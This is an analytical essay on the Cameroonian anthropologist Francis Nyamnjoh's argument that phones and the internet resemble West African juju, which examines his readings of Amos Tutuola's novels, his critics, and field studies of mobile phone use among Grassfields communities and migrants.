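# Francis B. Nyamnjoh on digital technologies as juju

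## Incompleteness and the borrowed bodies in Tutuola's novels

Francis B. Nyamnjoh is a Cameroonian anthropologist, novelist and media scholar who argues that human beings are incomplete by nature and manage by extending themselves with other people, objects and powers. In his view, phones, computers and the internet belong with the charms, spells and potions that West and Central Africans have long used for the same purpose, and which he roughly translates as "juju". He developed the idea largely by reading the novels of the Nigerian writer Amos Tutuola, whose characters rent limbs and turn into lizards.

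Nyamnjoh was born in 1961 in Bum, in the English-speaking part of Cameroon. He earned a doctorate in the sociology of communication at Leicester and has been professor of social anthropology at the University of Cape Town since 2009. Before that, he ran the publications of CODESRIA, the pan-African social science council in Dakar, and helped found Langaa, a volunteer press for African scholarship and stories. In the interview *Convivial Scholarship in an Incomplete World* (Mohan and Nyamnjoh, 2024), he connects his interest in borders with a youth spent crossing them, from one Grassfields kingdom to another and then from English into French.

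### The four terms

Nyamnjoh's other terms depend on the idea of incompleteness. He set it out in a lecture at STIAS (2015), a South African research institute, and in an article with the same title, *Incompleteness*, which calls it "the normal order of things". He means a permanent condition that no missing piece could fix, whereas in everyday English the word suggests a defect. In *Drinking from the Cosmic Gourd* (2017), a lecture based on his book of that name, he applies the idea to people, nature, the supernatural and every social category. No race, class, gender, generation or religion is complete without the rest, he argues, and Africa and the world are each incomplete without the other.

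Compositeness is the state of being made up of what one owes to others. Nyamnjoh comes closest to deriving it in the interview with Mohan. Human beings are incomplete and on the move, and movement brings encounters with other humans, with non-humans and with the supernatural. If no encounter is winner-takes-all, then "every human is a composite" of all of them. That condition seems a lot to grant, since plenty of encounters do end with a winner taking nearly everything, and Nyamnjoh has written at length about colonialism. But he may not need it, because he also holds that the West reached its leading position by borrowing bits and pieces from all over, which would make the conqueror as composite as anyone else.

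Nyamnjoh writes that when a task exceeds their powers, Tutuola's incomplete creatures look for ways to "activate themselves to commensurate levels of potency". They do this through relationships with others who are also incomplete, and through technologies of self-extension such as juju. A person can acquire these technologies and also lose them, and power on this view is temporary.

Conviviality is "recognition and provision for the fact or reality of being incomplete". It includes the ordinary sense of good company, but Nyamnjoh emphasizes repairing relationships rather than breaking them off, and he also offers conviviality as an answer to unequal power. The article *Incompleteness* adds that people draw on each other's powers to become more effective, "never as a ploy to becoming complete". Collecting extensions in the hope of one day needing nobody is therefore contrary to conviviality.

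### A storekeeper's novels

Amos Tutuola (1920–1997) grew up in Abeokuta, in the Yoruba country of western Nigeria, the son of Christian cocoa farmers. He had six years of frequently interrupted schooling, which ended after his father died in 1939. He then trained as a blacksmith and worked as one for the Royal Air Force from 1942 to 1945. Nyamnjoh emphasises that job because it put Tutuola around aeroplanes and bombs for three years, while critics have professed surprise at finding them in his novels, as though he could only have got them from Europe. According to the anthology *Under African Skies*, Tutuola was a messenger in the Department of Labour when he wrote *The Palm-Wine Drinkard* (1952). *My Life in the Bush of Ghosts* followed in 1954, and from 1956 he earned his living as a storekeeper for the Nigerian Broadcasting Corporation.

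Dylan Thomas praised Tutuola's first novel in the *Observer*, and British and American reviewers mostly followed him. Educated Nigerians had spent years perfecting their English, and they were appalled to see reviewers in London applaud a man who had not. Nyamnjoh blames their reaction on a colonial schooling that prized pure English and punished anything else, but he grants that they had a case. Ulli Beier, a German scholar at Ibadan who wrote under the name Akanji, pointed out that Faber and Faber had left even plain spelling mistakes uncorrected, such as "guord" for "gourd", and accused the publisher of inviting readers to laugh at the author. Peter du Sautoy of Faber described the book as "the unsophisticated product of a West African mind", which lends some support to Beier's accusation.

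### The complete gentleman

The narrator of *The Palm-Wine Drinkard* is a rich man's son who does nothing but drink. When his palm-wine tapster falls from a tree and dies, he sets out to find the dead man. The head of a town offers to tell him where to look if he first brings back a missing daughter.

The daughter had refused every suitor. One market day she saw a "complete" gentleman, tall, finely dressed and so handsome that, Tutuola writes, he would have fetched at least £2,000 as an article for sale. She left her goods and followed him home. After about twelve miles he turned off into an endless forest and began returning his body parts, which he had hired from different owners. At each owner's place he pulled off the hired part and paid the "rentage". He returned his left foot and then his right, after which he crawled. He then returned his belly, ribs and chest, then his arms, his neck,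 and finally the skin and flesh of his head, which left only a Skull. When the lady tried to turn back, he stopped her, remarking that she wanted to leave now that he was a "half-bodied incomplete gentleman". He took her to a hole in the ground full of other Skulls, sat her on a frog and tied to her neck a cowrie shell that struck her dumb and shrieked whenever she tried to escape.

Tutuola never says why the Skull wanted a body. In a favourable review of *Drinking from the Cosmic Gourd*, Jude Fokwang writes that the Skull comes from Dead's Town and borrows the parts to win the affection of a lady he has noticed among the living. Neither detail is in the novel, where the Skull lives in the forest and the lady pursues him, while he tells her to go home until he is tired of repeating it. He also returns to the market with a complete body when she is already his prisoner, so it is hard to believe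 that he hired the parts for her sake.

The rescue illustrates activation at length. The narrator, known as "Father of gods who could do anything in this world", sacrifices a goat to his juju and goes to the market, where he recognises the gentleman for what he is. Even so, he cries in a corner because he was not made so beautiful. He then remembers that the man is only a Skull and thanks God, but is still attracted to him. He uses a juju to follow as a lizard, becomes a man again in the hole, and dissolves into air when the Skulls rush at him with a second cowrie. On his next attempt he gets the lady out, turns her into a kitten, puts her in his pocket and flies home as a sparrow.

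His powers run out there. The lady still cannot speak or eat, and he cannot get the cowrie off her neck. He goes back, again as a lizard, and watches the Skull cut two leaves and speak over each of them. The lady must eat one to talk again and the other to loosen the cowrie. The Skull throws the leaves down and jumps away. The narrator picks them up and cooks them, and both work. He claims he can do anything, but he needs his enemy's medicine to finish the rescue, which clearly illustrates Nyamnjoh's idea of incompleteness.

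Nyamnjoh draws a lesson about debt from Tutuola's stories. He argues that dependence on others will always get in the way of independence, and asks readers to see "debt and indebtedness as a normal way of being human". The error, for him, is passing oneself off as self-made. In an address to South African psychologists, Nyamnjoh (2024) links this "illusion of completeness" to contests in which the winners leave their debts with their victims. The idea was already in the title of his 2015 article "Amos Tutuola and the Elusiveness of Completeness", published in *Stichproben*, the Vienna journal of African studies. Fokwang uses the gentleman to criticise the universities. He compares him to the imported ready-made clothes that fathers bought in the 1970s to show their success, and then to Western theories that African scholars adopt for the same reason.

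The story illustrates borrowing very well, since the gentleman looks complete enough to stop a market and every part of that appearance belongs to somebody else. It fits debt less well. The Skull returns each item and pays in full, and whatever his faults, he does not hide his debts from his creditors. Once he has paid the rent, he owes the owner of the foot nothing more, whereas the indebtedness that Nyamnjoh recommends is a standing relationship that nobody expects to clear. The episode therefore illustrates incompleteness much better than conviviality. Tutuola attaches a different moral, under a heading in capitals that warns against following an unknown man's beauty, and the lady herself regrets not marrying as her father told her to. The narrator then says he cannot blame her, since he would have followed the gentleman too.

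### Minds and their containers

The narrator remains himself when he becomes a lizard, a sparrow or air. Tutuola's fiction also has recurring "born and die" babies, whose consciousness exists before they enter a body and after they leave it. Nyamnjoh draws from these examples the more radical claim that bodies in this universe are vehicles or envelopes, and that consciousness matters more than whatever houses it. He writes that consciousness "can inhabit any container", human or non-human, animate or inanimate, visible or invisible. He calls it "downloadable" and "outsourceable", and remarks in passing that Tutuola would make good company for people now trying to build humanoid robots to receive the uploaded minds of the dead.

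The novel supports this. Death's drum ties up a visitor on command. Drum, Song and Dance are living creatures. The narrator's son, burnt to ashes along with a house, rises from the ashes as half a baby and talks in a low voice "like a telephone". If a mind can move between such bodies and objects, whether something is a person or a thing depends on who or what inhabits it at the moment, and an object that adds to someone's powers may be more than a tool.

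In the same passage, Nyamnjoh also says that an outside agent can use juju to control a container's form and actions, whatever is inside it. This is easy to confuse with his first point, but a thing that houses a mind is different from a thing that someone else controls. The cowrie on the lady's neck could be either. Nyamnjoh is describing how Tutuola's world works and does not offer a way to tell them apart. A reader can accept his description in full without believing that any actual object is conscious.

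An episode in the second novel seems well suited to an argument about screens. Bernth Lindfors retells and quotes it in *Amos Tutuola's Television-handed Ghostess*. The hero has been lost among ghosts for twenty-four years when a ghostess three feet high, covered in sores and maggots, offers to get him home if he licks the sores every day for ten years. She opens her hand, and in the palm, "exactly as a television", he sees his town, his mother and his brother. When he looks again, he sees his mother treat a baby's sore foot with a local remedy. He tries it on the ghostess, who is well within a week, and when he next looks into her palm he finds himself under a fruit tree near his home.

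In the 2017 lecture, Nyamnjoh suggests a conversation between the jujus of Tutuola's universe, which tame time and space, and television, the internet and mobile phones, but he does not use the ghostess. Tutuola had never seen a working television set when he invented her, and Lindfors traces her hand to West African divination, in which a client or a medium may look into a pot of liquid to see the other world. Lindfors quotes a man whom a diviner set before such a pot at the age of nine. The boy saw nothing, and the diviner blamed the witchcraft in him. If Lindfors is right, Tutuola already had the idea of seeing at a distance and took only the name for it from Europe.

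### Can a novel show how people think?

Nyamnjoh treats fiction as a guide to what people in West Africa, and well beyond it, take to be real. He argues that Tutuola's novels are "not just works of fiction" but rest on the lived realities of Yoruba society, which many other African communities share, and that ordinary people across the continent tell similar stories. In his view, scholars have missed this because they label the material "superstition" or "magic" before examining it. He also presents Tutuola as a kind of fieldworker. According to Tutuola's son Yinka, the novelist spent his annual leave in his village with a reel-to-reel tape recorder, buying palm-wine for guests who competed late into the night to tell the best story. Nyamnjoh also finds support from a fellow anthropologist, James Ferguson. His *Introduction* on Ferguson welcomes Ferguson's call to bring in the insights of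 fiction writers, and mentions that Ferguson had endorsed Nyamnjoh's novel *Intimate Strangers* alongside his academic work.

The best-known complaint came from the novelist and scholar Sanya Osha in *A literary Sarah Baartman*, a review of the 2017 book for the *Johannesburg Review of Books*. Osha accepts that Nyamnjoh is hard on anthropology's treatment of Tutuola. But he objects that by making Tutuola the spokesman of unheard rural Africans, Nyamnjoh "keeps Tutuola quartered in anthropology's terrain", where readers had always patronised him. Osha wanted critics to treat Tutuola fully as a literary writer and to read him beside D. O. Fagunwa, an earlier Yoruba-language novelist whom Osha considers the more original artist.

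Seven years later, Osha reached a different verdict in *We Can Re-invent Ourselves and Our Future*, a review of Nyamnjoh's *Incompleteness, Mobility and Conviviality* (2024). The review contrasts Nyamnjoh with academics who anthropologise Tutuola and credits him with "affirming" Tutuola's "literary qualities". The change should not count as a retraction, because Osha was reviewing a different book and had by then joined the University of Cape Town, where Nyamnjoh teaches. It does suggest that the quarrel was mostly about respect. Classifying Tutuola's stories as literature or anthropology does not settle whether they are good evidence of belief.

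The evidence on that question is mixed. The tape recorder and the versions of the complete gentleman story found outside the novel are good reasons to think that Tutuola did not make up his universe alone. But Lindfors shows that Tutuola took a great deal from Fagunwa's books, so a motif the two men share may have been borrowed from Fagunwa and not be independent evidence of what villagers thought, though Lindfors believes that both drew on oral tradition. Close reading would help, but there has been too little of it. In *Understanding "The Palm-Wine Drinkard"*, Patrick Colm Hogan complained that critics argued about the novel's value or looked for its sources and left nearly all its details unexamined.

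The harder problem is that people competing for applause over free palm-wine tell stories that will hold an audience's attention, and a listener can enjoy one about a Skull in rented limbs without believing that such a creature exists. Tutuola's novels are strong evidence that these ideas were familiar and that people could follow them without explanation, but Nyamnjoh needs evidence of what people do to show that anyone lives by them.

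## Nyamnjoh's case that digital technologies are juju

### From Accra to Frankfurt

In his 2017 lecture on Tutuola, Nyamnjoh mentioned the likeness between jujus and mobile phones only in passing. The following year he made it the centre of a keynote in Accra, at the International Communication Association's second African conference. The University of Ghana's *Invitation to the Africa Regional Conference of the International Communication Association* (2018) announced an opening address on 7 November by Ghana's vice-president, Mahamudu Bawumia. It did not mention Nyamnjoh, but an audience member recalls both speeches in a blog post, *New Publication*. Bawumia talked about his government's digital initiatives, according to the University of Ghana. Nyamnjoh told the same audience that juju was "not much different from today's technology".

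The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reported murmurs and laughter. Nyamnjoh said that juju and information technology both let people appear where they cannot physically be, need activating before use, and tend to disappoint when one needs them most. Some participants agreed with him, including a student who thought that Africans could innovate more if they drew on their beliefs. In the quoted remarks, Nyamnjoh said only that the two are alike. The reporter went further than anyone quoted and wrote that information technology "finds its bedrock" in juju, which would make juju its origin.

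Nyamnjoh made one historical claim in Accra, that Africa's technological development "was stunted" because encounters with the West led people to dismiss juju as primitive or satanic. To support it, he would need examples of techniques that Africans stopped developing because of such labels, and MyJoyOnline reports none. *ICTs as Juju* (2020), an essay for the International Sociological Association's magazine, *Global Dialogue*, remains the clearest short statement of his case, and he was wise to leave the claim out of it.

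On 19 June 2023 he presented the argument again in Frankfurt, as the third of four Jensen Memorial Lectures at the Frobenius Institute, a centre for anthropological research. His summary of the series, *Incompleteness, mobility and conviviality* (2023), differs from the essay in a few places. In 2020 he had attributed the belief in incompleteness to all of West and Central Africa, but in the summary he attributes it to "the Cameroon Grassfields where I grew up". The narrower claim is much easier to defend, although he generalises about the whole region again a few lines later. He also invites scholars to explore "the conceptual potential of the term Juju" once they have freed it of prejudice.

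Langaa, the press he helped found, published the lectures as *Incompleteness, Mobility and Conviviality* (2024), though the distributor, African Books Collective, dates the e-book to 5 December 2023. According to the table of contents on YouScribe, a document-sharing site, the juju lecture runs to almost a hundred pages, about as many as the other three lectures combined. It has had little independent scrutiny so far. Osha's review of the book skips the juju lecture, and Nyamnjoh thanks Osha, among others, for commenting on drafts. Mamadou Diawara, who wrote the preface, praises Nyamnjoh in the Frobenius Institute's *Publication of the Ad. E. Jensen Lecture 2023* for "taking seriously an ancestral tradition of self-extension", but Diawara works at the institute, which hosted the lectures.

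### The argument in five steps

Nyamnjoh returns to incompleteness every few paragraphs of his 2020 essay and does not number his steps, but his argument is roughly as follows.

1. Human beings are incomplete, and so are nature, the supernatural and everything that people do or make.
2. Incomplete people look for powers that their bodies lack. At the limit they would like to know everything, do anything and be everywhere.
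3. In West and Central Africa, people have long turned to juju for such powers.
4. Phones, computers and the internet supply powers of the same kinds.
5. What West and Central Africans have thought about juju can therefore help scholars to understand digital life.

Nyamnjoh's conclusion requires only that digital technologies resemble juju, and he mostly claims no more than that. He writes that he "likens" them to juju. Elsewhere in the essay he calls the smartphone a juju outright, a stronger claim that adds nothing to the argument.

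Nyamnjoh reports a "widespread belief" that juju enhances human abilities, and he calls juju a technology that "enables us" to go beyond our natural strengths. He assumes that charms work and never argues for it. A sceptic will object that they don't, whereas anyone can check that a phone works by calling somebody. But Nyamnjoh's argument could survive even if no charm has ever worked. People who believe that a neighbour can act on them from miles away have to decide whom to trust and how to protect themselves, and they have to wonder whether the person sitting in front of them is really there. They may have thought about these problems carefully and well long before anyone owned a phone.

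The objection does defeat a more ambitious version of the argument. A reviewer of Nyamnjoh's fiction, writing on the website of CRASC, an Algerian research centre, asks why scientists accept invisible connections through cyberspace and phones but dismiss the ones that diviners report. The obvious answer is that engineers can trace a phone's connection, and cut and restore it at will. Nyamnjoh's case does not require juju to pass that test, and it is stronger if he does not claim that juju can.

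The last step has a more awkward problem. Nyamnjoh wants African thought about juju to explain digital technology. Yet he also writes that "we have come to understand" the world of juju "a great deal better only more recently", thanks to the internet and the mobile phone. Here he explains juju through digital technology, which makes the old beliefs intelligible to people who used to laugh at them. That is a worthwhile result for an anthropologist, but it gives a scholar of the internet no reason to read about juju.

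He answers that such a scholar would learn to stop thinking in dichotomies. In the 2023 summary he writes that humans are present in things and things in humans, and that both are "open-ended dynamic composites". On Nyamnjoh's view, no user was complete before the phone arrived, as someone assumes who starts from a dichotomy and asks what the phone does to its user. A trader who handles her customers, debts and family quarrels on one phone is partly in that phone, and a researcher who interviews her without it misses that part of her. The approach is plausible, but he recommends it far more often than he applies it.

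### What a phone and a charm have in common

Nyamnjoh returns most often to the power of being present at a distance. He describes a belief, which outsiders label witchcraft, that a person can be in several places at once, "in whole or in fragments". In *Uncontaining Mobility* (2022), a lecture on borders after Covid-19, he gives the example of relatives abroad who attend weddings and funerals at home over Zoom or WhatsApp, and so avoid repeated tests and the risk of quarantine. A video call transmits fragments of a person, mainly face and voice, and he concedes that callers must rely on memory for smell and touch. He then asks whether unwanted migrants could regain their freedom of movement this way, by crossing borders undetected. But people who want to cross a border usually want to live on the other side, which Zoom does not let them do. He also admits that the people hardest hit by migration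 controls are the least likely to be able to afford the gadgets.

The same devices make people absent while they are present. Nyamnjoh gives no example of this in the essay, but an example would be a wedding guest who spends the meal on his smartphone, answering messages from another town instead of talking to the people at his table.

A smartphone also shows what Nyamnjoh means by activation. It can do little until someone has added applications and contacts and connected it to Wi-Fi or a hotspot. In Accra he spoke of activation as something people do to an object before they use it, but in the essay he calls juju "activators" of the people who own them. The two uses are compatible, because a person gets the phone working and the phone then lets that person do things they could not do before.

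Juju and digital technologies both come from specialists. Clairvoyant or spiritual experts usually prepare juju, and software designers write a banking app that a customer uses to send money home. Hardly any of the app's users could have written it, and few could find out what else it does with their data.

Nyamnjoh introduces the hidden network with a proverb from Chinua Achebe's novel *Arrow of God*, about a little bird that dances in the middle of the path while its drummer sits in the bush nearby. A laptop opening a web page likewise depends on a router, cables and a distant server, and its owner sees almost none of this and controls even less. This helps explain why such devices fail when people most need them, since a laptop in perfect order still cannot join a meeting when the connection is down. Nyamnjoh thinks this dependence should discourage hubris in anyone who relies on juju,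 old or new.

Nyamnjoh does not discuss what people conclude when a charm or a device fails, and here charms and laptops seem to differ. The diviner whose young client saw nothing in the pot blamed the boy, whereas the owner of a dead laptop blames the battery and can quickly check whether that is right. If African ideas about juju are to guide research on digital life, it matters a good deal whether they include blaming the client for a failure, because that would keep people from ever discovering that a charm doesn't work.

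### The body as the first juju

Nyamnjoh extends the comparison to the human body. Our bodies, "if well cultivated", can become "phenomenal juju" and allow us extraordinary feats, and in this sense they have the potential to be our "first juju". But even the best-trained body eventually meets a challenge that calls for something more. Years of training let a sprinter run faster than most people, for example, but the sprinter still needs more than legs to reach another continent by evening.

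Self-extension sounds like adding something to a self that already exists, so if the body is itself an extension, it is unclear what is doing the extending. Nyamnjoh could reply, with Tutuola, that a body is only the container a person happens to start with, but he does not say so in the essay. A reader who rejects that picture can still accept the weaker point that nobody begins from an unaided human condition and adds technology later. A child who learns to swim or to count on her fingers is already working on her body to get more out of it, and she learns these things from other people.

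Nyamnjoh's qualification "if well cultivated" implies that a body is not automatically juju. On this reading, juju is something people have worked on until it has unusual potency.

### Why extension never completes

Nyamnjoh says that people can never have enough powers, even if they keep adding them. As they acquire extensions, they encounter "all manner of extensions" that they have not mastered. The ones they do have tend to work only partly, and only some of the time. Some extensions "actually undermine the degree of completion one thought one had achieved". Nyamnjoh gives no example of this last effect, but a man who stores every number in his phone may discover, when the battery dies, that he no longer knows his sister's number, which he knew before he had the phone.

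These observations describe how technology usually behaves, so they cannot show that completeness is impossible. Better devices might fail less often, and a patient user might master more of them. Nyamnjoh can say "never" because by completeness he means self-sufficiency. Someone who gains a power through a phone relies on the phone, its makers and a telephone company, so collecting such powers cannot make a person self-sufficient, however well they work. This argument is sound, but it shows little about digital technologies in particular, because it applies equally to a pair of spectacles. The claim that extensions can undo earlier gains is more interesting, because researchers could test it on particular devices and might find it false of some of them.

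Nyamnjoh also draws the moral lesson that borrowed powers should point people to "the humility of being composite" and to what they owe others. These powers may well have the opposite effect. An expensive new phone does not obviously make its owner humbler, and Nyamnjoh himself complains that phones encourage narcissism and keeping up appearances. Humility would be a reasonable response to depending on so many strangers, but people have to notice that dependence first, and phone companies work hard to hide it.

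Nyamnjoh is not hostile to technology. Without the "creative effervescence" of juju, he writes, life would be ordinary and routine, and societies would lose the ability to reinvent themselves. He accepts the desire to be everywhere at once but objects to people who think they have achieved it, or that they achieved it alone.

### Books, washing machines and nuclear weapons

By the end of the essay, juju has become a very broad category. In Accra, Nyamnjoh's examples of modern self-extension included photographs, computers, the internet and the mass media. In 2020 he also includes books, electricity, washing machines, artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons, and he twice glosses juju in brackets as "technics and technologies". If juju simply means technology, then the claim that phones are juju means only that phones are technology, which is uncontroversial.

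Juju was already a broad category before Nyamnjoh included phones in it, because the one word stands in for many local names. A scholar could not learn from it how the people of one town distinguish a protective medicine from a love charm.

The items on his list also do not share the properties that are supposed to make phones like juju. A washing machine has specialist makers, depends on pipes and power lines that its owner rarely thinks about, and can break down when it is most needed, but it does not make anyone present elsewhere. A printed book carries its author's words to people she will never meet, but it needs no network once the reader has it, and it hardly ever fails. Nuclear weapons influence distant governments without being fired, rather like a curse, but they do not make anyone present elsewhere either.

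Nyamnjoh's essay suggests what the word "juju" adds to "tool", though he does not address the question himself. People usually describe a tool by the job it does and assume that its user is in charge. Nyamnjoh describes juju by the powers it gives its owner, especially the power to "influence, persuade, and control situations and others", and he does not assume that the owner is in charge. Someone else prepared the juju, it depends on connections the owner cannot see, and other people may have stronger juju. Calling a phone juju therefore prompts two questions that people seldom ask about a hammer, namely who gave the phone its powers and who else can use them.

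The word "juju" also arouses a suspicion that "tool" does not. Nyamnjoh wants scholars to drop their prejudices against juju, but he heads one part of the essay "Juju: A necessary evil?" and observes that people use juju for good or bad, in love or in hate. He should preserve some of that suspicion. Someone who hears that a rival has acquired a powerful juju will wonder who the target is, and it makes sense to wonder the same about some technologies, such as drones and social media accounts, though not about others, such as washing machines.

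On this answer, some things are juju to a much greater degree than others. The smartphone, which Nyamnjoh calls "one of the most sensational juju in vogue", is a central case because it has all the shared properties and connects its owner to other people who can act on her in turn. The washing machine barely qualifies. Nyamnjoh could easily accept this, because he already holds that there are hierarchies among juju, but he would have to give up the long list. Doing so would barely weaken his argument, since the washing machines and books do not support his case about phones.

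## Whether the comparison explains how people use phones and the internet

### Healers online

Nyamnjoh's comparison explains how people use their phones only if they apply to them some of what they know or believe about charms and diviners. A smartphone can have every property he finds in juju without its owner ever thinking of it as juju. In that case, the comparison would describe the phone well but wouldn't explain what its owner does with it.

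In Global Dialogue, Nyamnjoh mostly likens devices to juju but sometimes calls them juju outright. The two descriptions are compatible if things are classified by purpose, since charms and phones are both means of self-extension. But a shared purpose doesn't mean that understanding charms helps explain how people use phones. A prayer for rain and an irrigation ditch are both ways of getting water to a field, but knowing a lot about prayer doesn't teach a farmer how to dig ditches.

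Nyamnjoh takes his examples from healers. He writes that a Google search for "marabout" together with France, Canada or Belgium turns up Muslim healers and diviners from Senegal, Mali and Niger, along with their agents, phone numbers and schedules abroad. In Cameroon, diviners summon relatives who have emigrated to appear on a computer, phone or tablet and answer for the troubles of the family they left behind. Some people call the healers' older techniques "African electronics". The trend extends well beyond his region. Baptist News Global describes an app that South African software engineer Nkosinathi Sangweni created in May 2022 to connect clients with diviners, fortune-tellers and tarot-readers.

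The marabouts are the weakest evidence for the comparison. They advertise on Google, but so do plumbers, and advertising a trade on a search engine doesn't make the search engine resemble that trade. The Cameroonian diviners are more interesting, but Nyamnjoh doesn't say whether anyone has called the absent relative who appears on the tablet. If a cousin in Brussels picks up a video call and answers the family's questions, the diviner is running an ordinary video call. If the cousin's face appears without a call, the tablet replaces the pot of liquid in which older diviners looked for absent people, and the family is treating the tablet as juju in the full sense.

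Healers had instruments that a screen could replace. In *Dazzled by New Media*, the Dutch anthropologist Peter Geschiere (2021) recalls a Ms Menduga, the most respected healer in her district when he began work among the Maka of eastern Cameroon in 1971. Her "mirror" was a narrow bottle with small sticks in a greyish fluid. She asked new clients whether they had gone out at night with the witches, then let the fluid run between the sticks, and a drop that stayed hanging meant the client had lied.

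A Zambian case comes closer to supporting Nyamnjoh's comparison. In *African Studies Keyword*, an essay on the idea of the human, Jia Hui Lee (2025) cites Friday Mufuzi's research on sorcerers who adopted electrical wires and gadgets early on because they thought these held enhanced energies. These sorcerers put technology and charms in one category, and a wire used this way would not need to carry a current.

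That last point brings back the sceptic's objection, because a phone works whatever its user believes, while a charm may depend on belief. Sasha Newell, an anthropologist in Brussels, partly answers this objection in an article for The Conversation, *How Ivorian cyber-scammers help us to understand the magic of the Internet*. Newell writes that a placebo can heal a patient who takes it for medicine, and that a person can die from being convinced that death is coming. Much of what happens online also depends on belief. An email that imitates a bank works only if the reader is fooled, and a false rumour ruins someone only if people believe it.

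So the objection applies to the network but not to what people do to each other over it. Nyamnjoh can still defend his comparison if he claims only that people influence one another through devices as they do through charms, by affecting what others expect and fear.

People seem to blame the client for failures of both juju and digital technology, so here beliefs about juju do suggest something to look for in digital life. Maka healers "armour" their clients against attack with medicines and baths, and Geschiere reports that the armour works only if the client obeys a list of prohibitions. People tell many stories of clients who came to harm because they broke one. When Geschiere returned in 1973, he found that Ms Menduga had lost her reputation. People said that the witches had bound her, rather than that her bottle had never worked. Someone whose email account has been broken into will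 often hear that he should have chosen a better password. Sometimes that is true, so a company with bad security can plausibly use it as an excuse. Geschiere compares the armour to attempts to discipline Facebook and block Russian trolls, and doubts that either gives much protection.

### Phones in the Grassfields

Nyamnjoh had studied phones for years before he compared them to juju. He edited two collections of research with Mirjam de Bruijn of the African Studies Centre in Leiden and Inge Brinkman. The first, *Mobile phones* (de Bruijn, Nyamnjoh and Brinkman, 2009), brought together scholars of Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Ghana, Mali, Sudan and Tanzania. It dates from the years when mobile phone use in Africa was growing fastest, with the share of Africans using one rising from one in fifty in 2000 to one in three in 2008. The editors wanted to know how people were changing the phone as well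 as how it was changing them. One chapter, van Beek's *The healer and his phone*, is about a Kapsiki healer in northern Cameroon.

In *Side@Ways*, de Bruijn, Nyamnjoh and Brinkman (2013) chose communities that had a long history of moving about and that others regarded as marginal, because they expected the phone to bring the most change there. The places covered include the Guéra region of Chad, the lower Casamance in Senegal, and Kom in the Cameroon Grassfields, where messengers used to carry news on foot. The editors use "marginal" to describe people who are cut off from obvious possibilities and whose many connections go unseen, so marginal people need not be isolated. In a lecture in Rozenberg Quarterly, de Bruijn gives the example of two phone users, Ahmadou and Ousmanou, from Mali and Chad. Their regions have poor roads and services, but the two men have contacts as far away as Europe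 and do not think of themselves as marginal.

The Cipher Brief's *Transforming Africa* says that the team followed people in remote parts of Cameroon, Chad and Mali from 2001 to 2011, and saw power hierarchies shift and travel increase. The increase in travel fits poorly with Nyamnjoh's emphasis on presence at a distance, since people who could be present by phone might be expected to travel less. Other things changed in that decade too, so the phone may not have caused the extra journeys, but it clearly did not replace them.

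The most useful evidence comes from near Francis Nyamnjoh's birthplace. For her Leiden doctoral thesis, *Bridging Mobilities* (2013), Henrietta Nyamnjoh interviewed and observed people from Pinyin and Mankon, two Grassfields communities, both at home and as migrants in South Africa and the Netherlands. In the 1980s Mankon had a single landline, which belonged to its king, the Fon, and was disrupted by cable theft. Pinyin never had a landline. When mobile phones arrived, the few owners ran up hills, climbed trees or stood in the middle of the road to find a signal. They also gained standing, because other families depended on them for news of relatives abroad.

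Mama Mangwi of Pinyin got a phone a few months after her son left for South Africa. Until then, she said in May 2010, she had thought people who walked along the road talking to nobody were lunatics, and now "I too have become mad". She compared phone use to madness, and the editors of the 2009 book chose talking drums for their subtitle. One joke is weak evidence, but if Grassfields people naturally understood phones as juju, it is a little surprising that the thesis chapter on the arrival of phones takes its title from madness. Madness fits how a person looks when talking to someone who isn't there, a drum fits the message, and juju fits best where a phone gives one person a hold over another.

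This happens among relatives. Migrants in Cape Town wanted to call home badly enough to use illegal connections, which they called *tuyaus*. But relatives who wanted something could also call them. In *Communication technologies and legitimate consumption*, an article on Cameroonians abroad and their families, Primus Tazanu notes that phone conversations often turn to who should receive money, when, and what for.

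Some migrants therefore made themselves hard to reach. A man called Joe joined Facebook and Skype in 2011 and was delighted by the free calls, but they cut into his business hours, and he soon stopped answering many of them, even when Skype showed him as available. Others never called home, and their families knew they were alive only because travellers had seen them. Henrietta Nyamnjoh calls this "disconnected presence" and uses the idea to challenge the sociologist Steven Vertovec, who had described cheap calls as the social glue of migrant life. She points out that too many unwanted calls can make a person unreachable.

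Joe was absent while present, to use one of Francis Nyamnjoh's favourite phrases. He fits less well with what Nyamnjoh hopes African kinship can offer. In his 2022 lecture on borders, Nyamnjoh takes up the Zambian anthropologist Owen Sichone's suggestion that Europe and the United States could learn from Africa's "resilient philosophies of kinship and solidarity", though Nyamnjoh concedes that not everyone shares them. Joe may well have shared them, but he also had a business to run. If an account of conviviality is to describe phone users, it has to allow for people who acknowledge their debts to their relatives but don't answer their calls.

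The comparison with juju fits this evidence, but Henrietta Nyamnjoh can explain her findings without it. She borrows an idea from Christian Licoppe, a sociologist of the telephone, that frequent short calls keep up a feeling of permanent connection. She adds that migrants decide for themselves how available to be. The price of airtime, which she says was still a problem in most rural areas, explains much of the rest. Migrants' income and working hours would predict who calls home better than their beliefs about charms would.

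These findings are old and mostly concern voice calls, because Mankon got its first internet café in 2010 and Pinyin had no internet access when the thesis appeared. Nyamnjoh's 2020 essay is about smartphones full of applications. A 2018 survey of the first twenty years of mobile telephony, *Mobile Phone Communication in the Mobile Margins of Africa*, again covered central Mali, English-speaking Cameroon and south-east Angola, and still focused mainly on marginality and social rank.

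### How African is it?

Like Nyamnjoh, Achille Mbembe, a Cameroonian political theorist in Johannesburg, finds digital life anticipated in older African ideas. He made this argument in "Future Knowledges", a lecture to the African Studies Association in Washington in December 2016. The lecture is available on video but has not been published as text. The fullest summary is in Newell and Pype (2021), *Decolonizing the Virtual*, the introduction to a set of replies. Mbembe began with South African students' demand to decolonise their universities, then argued that computing is changing what counts as knowledge everywhere, and finally asked what an African form of computing might be. He said that objects in older African societies held energy and vitality and could be as flexible as living beings, and that people there were "constantly in search of a supplement to their humanhood".

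That is very close to self-extension, but Mbembe hardly drew on Nyamnjoh or several other African thinkers, which Newell and Pype regret. They make up for it by quoting Nyamnjoh's definition of juju and applying it themselves to artists in Kinshasa, internet scammers in Abidjan, Eritrean nationalists abroad and Cameroonian healers. They also object to Mbembe's word "precolonial" because it suggests an untouched Africa, when Africans had been dealing with outsiders for centuries.

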